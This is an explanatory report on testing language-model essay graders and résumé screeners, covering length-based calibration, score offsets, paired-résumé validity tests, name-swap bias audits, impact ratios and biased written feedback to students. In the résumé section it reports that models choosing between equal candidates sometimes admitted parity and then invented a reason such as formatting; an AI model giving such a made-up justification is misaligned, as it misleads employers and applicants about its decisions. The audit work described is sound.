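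Their best method averages the scores of the three best models and adds the essay's length. In one run with 100 human-scored essays, the formula was:

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average model score) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

The researchers chose the coefficients that best predict the human scores. Five cut-points, at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03, divide s into the six score levels. The researchers first set the cut-points so that the share of essays at each level matched the share in the human scores, then moved them one at a time to get the highest QWK on the 100 essays.

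Suppose all three models give a 610-word essay a 3. The natural logarithm of 610 is about 6.41, so s = −6.91 + 1.71 + 8.91, or about 3.71. (The researchers report 3.68, presumably because they used unrounded coefficients.) This value of s is between the third and fourth cut-points, so the essay's score rises to 4, compared with the human score of 5.

The table gives the average results on essays outside the calibration set of 100:

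| Method | QWK | Share of human 5s and 6s that got a 5 or 6 | Two or more points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncalibrated | 0.575 | 9% | 6.6% |
| Best model, calibrated | 0.538 | 53% | 19.6% |
| Three models, calibrated | 0.621 | 49% | 10.2% |
| Length alone, calibrated | 0.688 | 58% | 6.1% |
| Three models and length, calibrated | 0.758 | 71% | 3.2% |

The combined method reached 0.716 with 25 human-scored essays and 0.771 with 400. A teacher could score 25 essays in an afternoon, so the improvement takes little work.

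The combined method also carried over fairly well to new assignments. When the researchers fitted the formula on essays from six assignments and applied it to a seventh, QWK averaged 0.74. The exception was an assignment on car-free cities, which had the longest essays. The method reached 0.63 on that assignment, compared with 0.70 for the best model without calibration.

### Whether length should count

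Word count predicts the human scores better than any open-weight model in the study. Without length, calibrating three models raises QWK only to 0.621, so most of the improvement to 0.758 depends on length, which had little effect on the models' own scores.

Longer essays may score higher because it takes a certain number of words to develop an argument, or because raters are simply impressed by length. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,389 essays in English by upper-secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. Trained raters gave longer essays higher scores, even after the researchers allowed for the students' English grades, their reading and listening skills and how good they thought they were at writing. This is some evidence that raters reward length itself, but it doesn't prove it, because two students with equally good English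 may still write arguments of different quality.

In a second study, 84 trainee teachers with no rater training scored essays chosen so that length and quality were unrelated. The trainees gave length too little weight compared with the professional raters. Fleckenstein and colleagues also cite two studies in which experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' scores. Experienced raters may have learned what length indicates about an essay, or they may have started using it as a shortcut.

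It also matters to a school what students will do once they know how the formula works. In the formula above, doubling an essay's length adds 1.39 × ln 2, or about 0.96, to s, which is more than the distance between any two neighbouring cut-points. Pasting the same essay in twice would therefore raise a score of 2, 3, 4 or 5 by at least one level, unless the models marked it down for repetition. An essay that gets a 3 from all three models receives a final score of 2 if it has fewer than about 260 words and 4 if it has more than about 500.

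Rangel and Davalos advise against using length as a scoring feature for consequential decisions. They suggest reporting how well length alone predicts the human scores, so that readers can see how much a grader adds. This seems right, because if a grader's QWK is 0.69 and word count alone achieves the same, the grader may be doing little more than counting words. The models' scores in this study depend less on length than the raters' scores do, and may be closer to the rubric in that respect, but this difference can only lower their QWK.

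### Correcting a constant offset

A simpler correction is to estimate the difference between a model's average score and the human average, then subtract it from the model's scores. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, measured this difference for five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on three essay collections. On essays by English learners, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored grammar an average of 1.04 points lower than human graders did on a scale of 1 to 5, and punctuation and spelling 1.05 points lower. It scored cohesion only 0.12 points lower.

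The prompts didn't mention that the writers were learning English, and Kucia and colleagues suggest that the models may have applied a native speaker's standard. If so, adding this fact to the prompt might remove some of the offset, though they didn't test this. The full rubric helped when the model gave a single overall score, but for most of the separate traits, scores were closer to the human ones when the prompt only named each trait than when it included the full rubric.

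The researchers also asked how many human-scored essays an operator needs to detect an offset. They took samples of 5 essays, then 10, then 15 and so on, until the 95% confidence interval for the average error excluded zero. On the learner essays, five were nearly always enough. On ASAP 2.0 the median was 10, but one combination of model and prompt needed 1,460 because its offset was tiny.

Five essays may be enough to show that an offset exists, but not to measure it well. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the average of five is uncertain by roughly 0.6 points in either direction. With 50 essays, the uncertainty falls to about 0.2 points.

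Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting offsets before considering retraining, but they didn't test how much this improves the scores. Uto's formula gives a rough estimate. Removing the offset from Llama 3.1 70B's grammar scores would raise QWK from 0.20 to about 0.49, a large gain but still well short of 0.70. For the content of essays in another collection, the model's average was only 0.18 points too high, but QWK was 0.39. Matching the raters' average and spread would raise it only to about 0.42, because the model and the raters ranked the essays differently.

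An operator also has to remeasure the offset after changing models, even within one family. In Rangel and Davalos's test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.04 points below the human average and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.28 above it.

### Résumés have no answer key

Comparing a model's ratings with those of an employer's recruiters is an imperfect check of accuracy, because recruiters often disagree and the employer may want to improve on their past choices. Castleman and colleagues avoid this problem by using pairs of résumés for which they know the right answer in advance.

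The study used 186 job descriptions from a recruiting website and had a language model list each job's required and preferred qualifications. A model then wrote a basic résumé that met every requirement and nothing more. It removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a weaker candidate, and added one, two or three preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. For the equal pairs, it reworded the basic résumé without changing the qualifications, and each version got a different name, or an award or membership that indicated race and gender. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the résumés, in case a screener favoured its own writing. The full set had 6,809 pairs.

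The screener could choose either candidate or call a tie. The researchers calculated two measures:

- **Criterion validity** is the share of unequal pairs in which the screener chooses the better candidate.
- **Discriminant validity** is the share of equal pairs in which it calls a tie.

Neither is much use alone. A program that always called a tie would have perfect discriminant validity and a criterion validity of zero. The table gives results for software engineering jobs, with ties for nurse practitioner jobs in the last column:

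| Model | Chose the better candidate | Called a tie when one was better | Called a tie when equal | Called a tie when equal (nurses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 6% | 99% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 9% | 90% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 4% | 37% | 61% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 80% | 20% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 96% | 99% |
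| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 18% | 23% |

Gemma 3 12B was almost as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at finding the better candidate, but it usually picked a winner even when neither candidate was better. Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite problem of not picking a winner when one candidate was better. These models are all from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but an employer can use its own job descriptions to repeat the test on a new model.

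Small differences were harder to spot. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 99% of the time across all the jobs from the recruiting website when the candidates differed by three qualifications. When they differed by one, its rate fell to between 87% and 93%, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-4o Mini's rate fell to between 50% and 59%. Castleman and colleagues expect that many applicants for competitive jobs differ by about one qualification.

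For most of the models, over 80% of the errors on pairs of unequal candidates were ties. A mistaken tie is better than choosing the weaker candidate, provided that someone reviews the ties. When the models chose between equally qualified candidates, they sometimes acknowledged that the qualifications were the same and then invented a reason for the choice, such as better formatting. Since the résumés also differed in wording, a wrong choice doesn't by itself show that the model reacted to the name or the award.

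The prompt also affects how readily a model rates two candidates as equal. When the researchers reworded their prompt by hand, Gemma 3 12B recognised 89% of equal pairs, up from 37%, but chose the better candidate in 69% of unequal pairs, down from 96%.

Some of the apparent errors may be good judgement. In one pair, the stronger résumé had an extra sentence about "technical curiosity and passion", and six of the nine models called a tie. A sensible recruiter might do the same, since anyone can write that. In another pair, one candidate had a computer science degree and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models called a tie. But the job description asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", so the second candidate may well have met the requirement. The researchers checked a sample of 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors, but these examples suggest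 that it is sometimes debatable whether one résumé is "plainly better".

Real résumés are also messier than artificial ones. When Castleman and colleagues built pairs from résumés that software engineers had posted on Reddit, criterion validity fell by an average of 9 percentage points, mostly because the models called more ties. The models still ranked in roughly the same order. Artificial pairs can therefore help identify screeners that are probably not worth using, but any that do well still need testing on real applications.

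### Human scores as a yardstick

Uto shows that a good program can agree with the average of two human raters more closely than the raters agree with each other, because each rater makes some random errors and averaging cancels part of them. Agreement between two raters is therefore not the most that a program can achieve, although people often treat it that way.

On an older collection of school essays, human raters agreed with one another at a QWK of 0.754. Uto estimates that a program as accurate as one rater would reach 0.805 against the raters' average, and a perfect program would reach 0.926. On a collection of essays by English learners, where raters agreed at only about 0.50, the estimates were 0.58 and 0.82.

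If the official ASAP 2.0 scores are averages of two raters, the same calculation, starting from 0.745, gives about 0.80 for a program as good as one rater and 0.92 for a perfect one. By that standard, Rangel and Davalos's calibrated scores, at 0.758, are slightly less accurate than a human rater's, and Ormerod and Kehat's trained models are about as accurate as a human rater.

These estimates assume that raters' errors are independent. If every rater overrates long essays or underrates a certain dialect, averaging more raters' scores won't remove the error. Uto acknowledges that such shared errors would make the calculated limits too high. They also undermine calibration, which reproduces them in the model's scores. An operator can't find such an error by computing QWK, because a grader that shares it will get a higher QWK than one that doesn't.

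Hiring decisions are an even weaker standard. Castleman and colleagues cite a review of 18 companies that sold pre-employment assessments, which found that only one had published validation studies for its models. Even an employer with good records knows only how well the people it hired perform. If a screener rejects the same kinds of applicants recruiters used to reject, the records can't show that both were wrong. The employer could interview a small random sample of the applicants the screener rejects, but it would have to hire some of them to find out how well they do the job.

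## Testing résumé screeners for race and gender bias

An employer can run a name-swap test, which changes only the name on each résumé, without knowing what score any applicant deserves. If the screener's answer changes for many résumés, and mostly in the same direction, the names must be responsible. Social scientists have used versions of this test on human employers for about fifty years, and researchers still compare models with the results of those tests.

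### Experiments on human employers

In 2001 and 2002, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers (*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, 2004). They usually answered each advertisement with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. One résumé in each pair got a name that is much more common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other got a name like Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They randomly chose which résumé got which kind of name, so the two groups were equally qualified on average.

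The economists took the first names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. So they dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are far more common among Black Americans but which many people don't associate with them.

Employers contacted 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience. Employers favoured the White applicants in 111 advertisements and the Black applicants in 46. In the other 1,166, they treated both groups alike, mostly by contacting nobody. Researchers now test models with the same kind of count, comparing how many cases favour each group.

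The gap was also wider among stronger résumés (4.1 points) than among weaker ones (2.3 points), because a better résumé helped White applicants but made little difference to Black applicants. A test that used only weak résumés would have underestimated the gap.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Between 2019 and 2021 they sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination.

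The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but it varied widely between companies, with some favouring men and others favouring women (standard deviation 2.7 points). A woman's name also slightly helped White applicants and slightly hurt Black ones. A model's average gap can likewise be near zero even if it favours men for one job and women for another.

Both experiments measured only whether an employer made contact, so they don't show who would have got the job. They also tested reactions to distinctive names, which many Black and White Americans don't have. A name can suggest social class as well as race, though neither study found much evidence that employers were responding to class.

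### Running the test on a model

A human employer would notice two identical résumés with different names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send different résumés and rely on averages. A model that reads each résumé in a new conversation has no memory of the previous one, so it can get exact copies. This makes the test more sensitive. The steps are:

1. Take the prompt and settings that the employer really uses, and a varied set of résumés. Include plenty near the cutoff, because a name is unlikely to change the decision on someone who is clearly unsuitable.
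2. Choose many names for each group and check that the model associates them with that group. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, asked their models to guess each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the guesses matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.
3. Make two copies of each résumé that differ only in the name and in whatever has to match it, such as the email address and pronouns.
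4. Score each copy in a separate conversation.
5. Count the pairs in which only one copy passes, and note which one.
6. Score some of the copies again under the same name, to see how often the answer changes by chance.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran one of the largest tests of this kind. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

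GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It said yes to only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and to only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap between the two groups' success rates depends only on these one-sided pairs:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

If race had no effect, a one-sided pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and each group would win about 698 of the 1,396. McNemar's test measures how far the real split is from an even one. With b and c as the two counts, the statistic is:

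χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

By chance alone, the value would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and would almost never reach 186. The calculation treats the pairs as independent, but four pairs share each advertisement, so Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis by resampling whole advertisements. This gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

### How many pairs a test needs

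An employer planning its own test can estimate the number of pairs it needs from the share of pairs that are one-sided, d, and the smallest gap it wants to detect, g:

n ≈ 7.85 × d / g²

The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the usual 5% significance threshold. If 5.8% of pairs are one-sided, as they were for GPT-3.5 Turbo, detecting a one-point gap takes about 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.01² ≈ 4,550 pairs. Detecting a half-point gap takes four times as many.

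A small test can therefore find "no significant bias" even when a screener is quite biased. With 200 pairs, an employer would expect about 12 to be one-sided, and the result would be significant only if those split at least 10 to 2. That split is a gap of 4 percentage points, nearly twice the one Kline and colleagues found among human employers.

Running many tests raises the chance of finding bias where there is none. If someone tests 14 unbiased models and uses the 5% threshold each time, there is about a 51% chance that at least one will look biased. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 14 would need a p-value below about 0.36%. An employer who tests for bias across several jobs and ethnic groups needs a similar correction.

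### Results for fourteen models

The table lists the models Gao and colleagues tested, roughly from oldest to newest. A positive gap favours White-named or male candidates, and a negative gap favours Black-named or female ones. Gaps of 0.40 points or less could be due to chance, given the number of models. The last column gives the share of Black–White pairs in which the two candidates got different answers, whichever candidate was favoured.

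| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | One-sided race pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.16 | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
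| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | not tested | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that favoured White-named candidates and the only one that clearly favoured men. The later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-named and female candidates. Gao and colleagues think that developers' training against discrimination first overcorrected the bias in the training text and then, in some models, brought the results closer to neutral. This fits Castleman and colleagues' idea of over-alignment, but Gao and colleagues didn't examine the training either.

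The evidence for a change between generations is weaker than it looks because it depends on a single model from 2023. Two of Meta's models, released four months apart in 2024, had race gaps of −3.01 and −0.16, so models of the same generation can differ as much as those of different generations. In addition, most of the commercial models in the audit were the smaller, cheaper versions.

The task differed from real screening in two ways. The prompt included the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date of the advertisement, but no list of requirements. The models also had to answer in one word, and Gao and colleagues switched off the written reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini normally produces. For unexplained reasons, GPT-OSS-120B answered yes for 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same.

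GPT-3.5 Turbo's race gap is about equal to the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues report for human employers. Gao and colleagues describe the model's gap as larger than the human one, but they put the human gap at 1.6 points. The comparison is rough because the model accepted 91% of candidates, while the employers contacted about 24%. GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected roughly 8% of White-named candidates and 10% of Black-named ones, so Black-named candidates were about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

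### Why other audits disagree

An often-cited earlier study, Wilson and Caliskan (2024), points the other way. It tested three embedding models, which retrieve résumés by text similarity. Its main result, as summarised by Webster (2025) in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, was that the models preferred White-associated names to Black-associated ones in 85% of tests, with the most extreme bias against Black men. The 85% figure doesn't indicate how large the preference was.

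Embedding models don't write replies, so developers have less reason to train them to avoid discrimination. Wilson and Caliskan's result is therefore mainly of historical interest to an employer who asks a current chatbot to judge résumés. It is still a reason to test the retrieval step, which may use an old embedding model that nobody has thought about for years.

#### Names, pronouns and descriptions

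Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) also found an advantage for men in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six ethnic groups, and kept the education, skills and work history the same. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In both roles, all five gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

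However, besides the name, the versions also differed in title (such as Mr. or Ms.), pronouns and a few descriptive phrases that followed gender stereotypes. A man might be described as "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman as "empathetic" and a "people manager". Keita and colleagues separated the effects of these differences in a further experiment with 300 résumés and four of the models, in which they gave some of the women the men's descriptions and some of the men the women's.

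The male descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four, by about $900 to $1,700, which was between a third and three fifths of the total gap. The rest of the gap in those four came from how the résumés described the work, and a sensible recruiter might also expect a technical lead to earn more than a people manager.

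This explains why GPT-4o mini favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' audit but estimated higher salaries for men in Keita and colleagues' main experiment. With the descriptions held constant, the male name, title and pronouns had no detectable effect on its estimates.

The measured size of a bias, and even its direction, can depend on which cue a researcher uses to signal a group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' answers.

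Stating a candidate's race or gender outright may affect a model's scores more than implying it with a name. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports large differences in how six open-weight models scored White and non-White candidates, and traces them mainly to explicit demographic labels in the prompt. Few real applications contain such labels, so the result is more relevant when a recruiter adds a note about an applicant's background than when a model sees only an ordinary résumé.

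#### Salaries, scores and choices

The gender bias found also depends on what the model is asked. When a DeepSeek model acting as an ordinary recruiter estimated salaries from otherwise identical descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns added $1,208. But when Gao and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3.1 whom to interview, it favoured women by 2.12 points.

The two studies used different prompts and perhaps different versions of the model, so their results aren't directly comparable. But the same model could plausibly produce both results. A salary estimate is partly a prediction of what employers pay, and men earn more on average, so a model that has learned this may repeat it. A decision to interview someone is a recommendation, and training against discrimination is most likely to affect recommendations. An employer who uses a model for both salary estimates and interview decisions needs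 to test it on each.

Rozado's experiment is a clearer example because the same models preferred women when choosing between two CVs but showed almost no preference when rating those CVs one at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran specified their analysis in advance, with 36 comparisons of applications that differed only in the name. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, none of the 36 remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and switching between rating and ranking changed the results about as much as the demographic differences did.

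#### The surrounding text

Details that have nothing to do with the applicant can also change the outcome. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that assertive wording in a job advertisement lowered women's scores, and that wording that emphasised cooperation partly reversed the effect. Realistic information about the employer can bring out biases that don't appear with a minimal prompt, so an employer should test the full prompt it uses, with its own advertisements.

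*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) describes an audit designed to provoke bias in three current models by using weaker candidates, a more casual prompt and the "culture fit" language that real employers use. Race and gender bias stayed very small throughout. The only consistent preference was for candidates who seemed more experienced, and most of this came from how the test résumés were constructed. The open-weight model also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. A check confirmed that the models could distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones, so the small gaps weren't simply due to the models ignoring the résumés.

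Together, the recent audits give little reason to expect a large, consistent penalty for Black or female names when a current model answers a simple screening question. Small gaps in either direction, depending on the model and the task, seem more likely. Small gaps can still matter when there are many applicants. If two groups each submit a million applications and their pass rates differ by one percentage point, about 10,000 more people from the favoured group will get through.

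The newest models in Gao and colleagues' audit date from spring 2026, and developers have released several generations since. An employer who uses a leading model from the second half of 2026 will probably find no published name-swap test of it. Results for an older model from the same company are a poor substitute because bias can change between models. OpenAI's models first favoured White-named candidates, then slightly favoured Black-named ones, and later showed no clear gap.

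### Steady averages and changing decisions

Names can change a model's answers even when the average gap between groups is near zero. In Gao and colleagues' race test, GPT-OSS-120B gave the two candidates different answers in 11.7% of pairs, although they differed only in name. It favoured the White-named candidate in 1,382 pairs and the Black-named candidate in 1,421, so the differences nearly cancelled out in the average.

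Some of these changes may be random. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which is meant to make a model give the same answer every time, but the answers can still vary. The only way to find out how much of the variation comes from the names is to run the same name more than once.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, tested résumé summaries for race and gender bias. They built artificial résumés from standard descriptions of job tasks and paired them with real advertisements. They made eight versions of each résumé, using names for men and women from four ethnic groups. Four small models, all from 2024, summarised every version twice, producing nearly a million summaries. The first three sentences of each summary had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how well the applicant suited the job.

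The average length of a summary differed by less than one word between the eight groups, and the average tone by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual sentences also stayed largely the same, but in a minority of cases the fourth sentence changed a lot. For one applicant for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name but of "staff management", which describes experience rather than ability, under a Black man's name.

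To see whether such changes matter, the researchers had GPT-4o mini and Gemma rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The two models saw either the whole résumé, the whole summary or only the fourth sentence. Suppose an applicant needs a 6 to get through, and two of the eight versions reach it. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight versions, and in 2 × 6 = 12 of them one version passes and the other fails. The flip rate for this applicant is 12/28, or 43%. These are the average flip rates when Gemma wrote the summaries:

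| Model giving the rating | Whole résumé | Whole summary | Fourth sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.6% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Gemma | 2.9% | 4.4% | 10.2% |

When the models read the whole résumé, some groups got consistently higher scores than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, the differences between groups were negligible, but individual decisions flipped much more often. Someone who compared only group averages would therefore choose the more erratic method.

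The risk seems to be greatest when a recruiter reads only the short verdict in the last line of each summary, which is the part that changes most. Whole summaries caused fewer flipped decisions than whole résumés for one model and more for the other, so summarising doesn't always make decisions less stable. Both raters were models, and a recruiter might pay less attention to a phrase like "ability to direct".

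Most of the instability wasn't specific to names. Of the cases in which a different name changed the fourth sentence a lot, 72% to 88% also changed a lot when the researchers ran the same name again. Names did have some effect, because pairs of names from different ethnic groups usually produced more large changes than pairs from the same group. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that employers run every application twice, unchanged, and send those with very different results to a person. This would catch roughly three quarters of the cases most sensitive to names, and the employer wouldn't need to know anyone's race or gender.

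### Selection rates among real applicants

The other standard test uses real applications the employer has received. The employer calculates the screener's pass rate for each group, then divides it by the highest group's pass rate to get the impact ratio. If the screener passes 12 of 100 men and 6 of 80 women, the pass rates are 12% and 7.5%, so the impact ratio for women is 7.5 / 12 = 0.625.

Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, and 0.625 is well below that. But with so few applicants, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time if the screener treated men and women alike. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, it would arise about one time in 600.

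A screener can also pass the four-fifths rule when a name-swap test clearly shows that it is biased. GPT-3.5 Turbo said yes to about 92% of White-named candidates and 90% of Black-named ones, a ratio of 0.98. The human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment had a ratio of 0.92, and those in Bertrand and Mullainathan's had 0.67. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest ratio among Gao and colleagues' models, about 0.79 for men compared with women.

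These ratios depend heavily on how many people pass. When nearly everyone does, the ratio has to be close to 1. If the employer raises the cutoff, the same scores can produce a much lower ratio. Gaebler and colleagues saw the pattern change with the cutoff when they had GPT-3.5 score 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. With a cutoff of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White ones. With a cutoff of 4, White applicants passed more often, and with a cutoff of 3 the groups were about equal. The estimates were imprecise, but an employer who reports the ratio for only one cutoff could easily give the wrong impression.

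Webster cites a much larger set of results, from a hiring platform whose models had assessed about 400,000 candidates for 26 employers. The impact ratios were 0.93 for Black compared with White candidates, 0.97 for Hispanic compared with White candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men. The researchers had ties to the platform, which had built a separate model for each job and designed it to limit differences between groups. The ratios may not hold for a general-purpose model given a prompt.

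#### Combining the two tests

To find out whether the screener or the applicants' qualifications explained the unequal selection rates, Gaebler and colleagues ran a name-swap test on the same 801 applications. They made eight versions of each application, for men and women from four ethnic groups, by changing the names, pronouns and other obvious clues to gender and ethnicity. The eight models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, generally gave moderately higher scores to women than to men, and to Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants than to White ones. Since the qualifications were the same in every version, the applicants' identities must have affected the scores.

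If an employer deletes every name before the model reads the résumés, the screener will pass a name-swap test, but it may still mark people down for a college, a club or a way of writing that is more common in one group. Selection rates reflect these effects, along with those of any earlier stage, such as a retrieval step that left out some applicants.

Equal selection rates can also hide bias. Suppose 30% of female applicants and 20% of male applicants meet the requirements. A screener that passes 20% of each group has an impact ratio of 1 but turns away at least a third of the qualified women. Selection rates also leave out anyone the advertisement discouraged from applying.

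A screener that picked people at random would do well on both tests, because its one-sided pairs would split evenly and its impact ratio would be close to 1 in a large pool. Webster audited the mid-2025 versions of eight AI services and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased couldn't reliably distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. An employer can check for this by adding unequal pairs like Castleman and colleagues'. If the screener often prefers the weaker applicant or can't tell the two apart, its equal treatment of names isn't a reason to use it.

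## Testing graders for differences between student groups

Deleting students' names before a model scores their essays doesn't rule out bias, because the writing itself contains signs of a student's first language and schooling.

### Signs of background in the writing

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess from an essay alone whether the writer was male or female and whether English was the writer's first language, and allowed it to answer "uncertain". The essays came from PERSUADE, the public collection of about 25,000 essays that Kwako and Ormerod used to train their scorer. Yang and colleagues left out assignments that relied on a source text or lacked information about the students, and set others aside as examples for prompts. That left 5,592 essays from six assignments.

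GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender for only about 8% of essays, but 92% of those guesses were right. It guessed first language for nearly every essay and was right 82% of the time. Always answering "native" would have been right more often, because 90% of the writers were native speakers. GPT-4o beat this baseline on only one assignment, about distance learning, where it was right 86% of the time and a quarter of the writers were non-native.

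Kwako and Ormerod found something similar on the same assignment. They tested whether the numbers their trained scorer computed while processing an essay also predicted the student's background. These numbers mostly predicted background weakly or not at all, but on the distance learning assignment they distinguished English learners from other students well (a kappa of 0.75). When Kwako and Ormerod trained separate models to predict students' backgrounds directly from the text, the models did best on English-learner status and low family income.

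These signs can overlap with the rubric's criteria. A writer whose first language has no articles may leave out "the" and "a". A lower score for this is fair if the rubric includes grammar, but a mistake if it covers only the quality of the argument. A school can't remove these signs as it would a name, because they are part of the work it wants to assess.

Researchers test graders by giving a model the same essay with different descriptions of the student, or by comparing the model's errors on real essays by students from different groups.

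### The same essay with a different description

Warr, Oster and Isaac (2023), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment of the first kind. It used ChatGPT 3.5, so the result is now dated. They submitted identical passages of student writing with different descriptions of the student's race, social class and school. Scores were higher when the prompt mentioned race than when it didn't, but students described as Black and as White got similar scores.

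Indirect descriptions had a different effect. According to *Racist or just biased?* (2024), an article by the research group, ChatGPT gave higher scores to a student described as Black but lower scores to one who "attended an inner-city school". In a later test, scores changed depending on whether the student listened to rap or classical music. The researchers concluded that the model was racist, but acknowledged that their own confirmation bias might have played a part. A school's location and a taste in music can suggest class as well as race, so these tests can't show which the model reacted to.

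School software may put a student's race into a prompt, even though few teachers would type it in themselves. Many school systems link test scores and attendance to demographic records, and products that promise personalised feedback could draw on those records.

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, tested how this information affects a model's written feedback. They took 600 essays by eighth graders from PERSUADE, half about community service and half about a landform on Mars that resembles a face. They told four models, all from 2024 or earlier, to act as a middle-school English teacher and comment on passages from each essay. They then reran the essays with one sentence added to the prompt, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White". Other sentences described the student's gender, achievement or motivation, or said that the student had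 a learning disability or was learning English.

The researchers counted how often each word appeared in the feedback under each description. If "grammar" makes up 30 of every 10,000 words in one set of comments and 20 in another, its odds are about 1.5 times as high in the first. They kept words that appeared at least 30 times and whose odds differed by more than chance would explain, then focused on those that stood out in more than one model's feedback.

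The feedback followed stereotypes. Students described by race, language or disability often got more praise and less substantive criticism. In examples from *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026), comments for girls used words like "love" and "wonderful", while boys got direct criticism and tasks to complete. Comments for Latino students were written as if their English was limited, and brought up family and culture. A student described as high-achieving was encouraged to address counterarguments, but when the same essay was attributed to a struggling student, the feedback corrected spelling and rewrote a sentence.

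Some of this may be what a teacher wants. A teacher who mentions that a student is learning English may want more comments on grammar. But if those comments replace advice on the argument, the student misses the harder part of learning to write. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that human teachers, especially White teachers, also overpraise minority students and hold back criticism. Comparing only scores would not reveal this problem.

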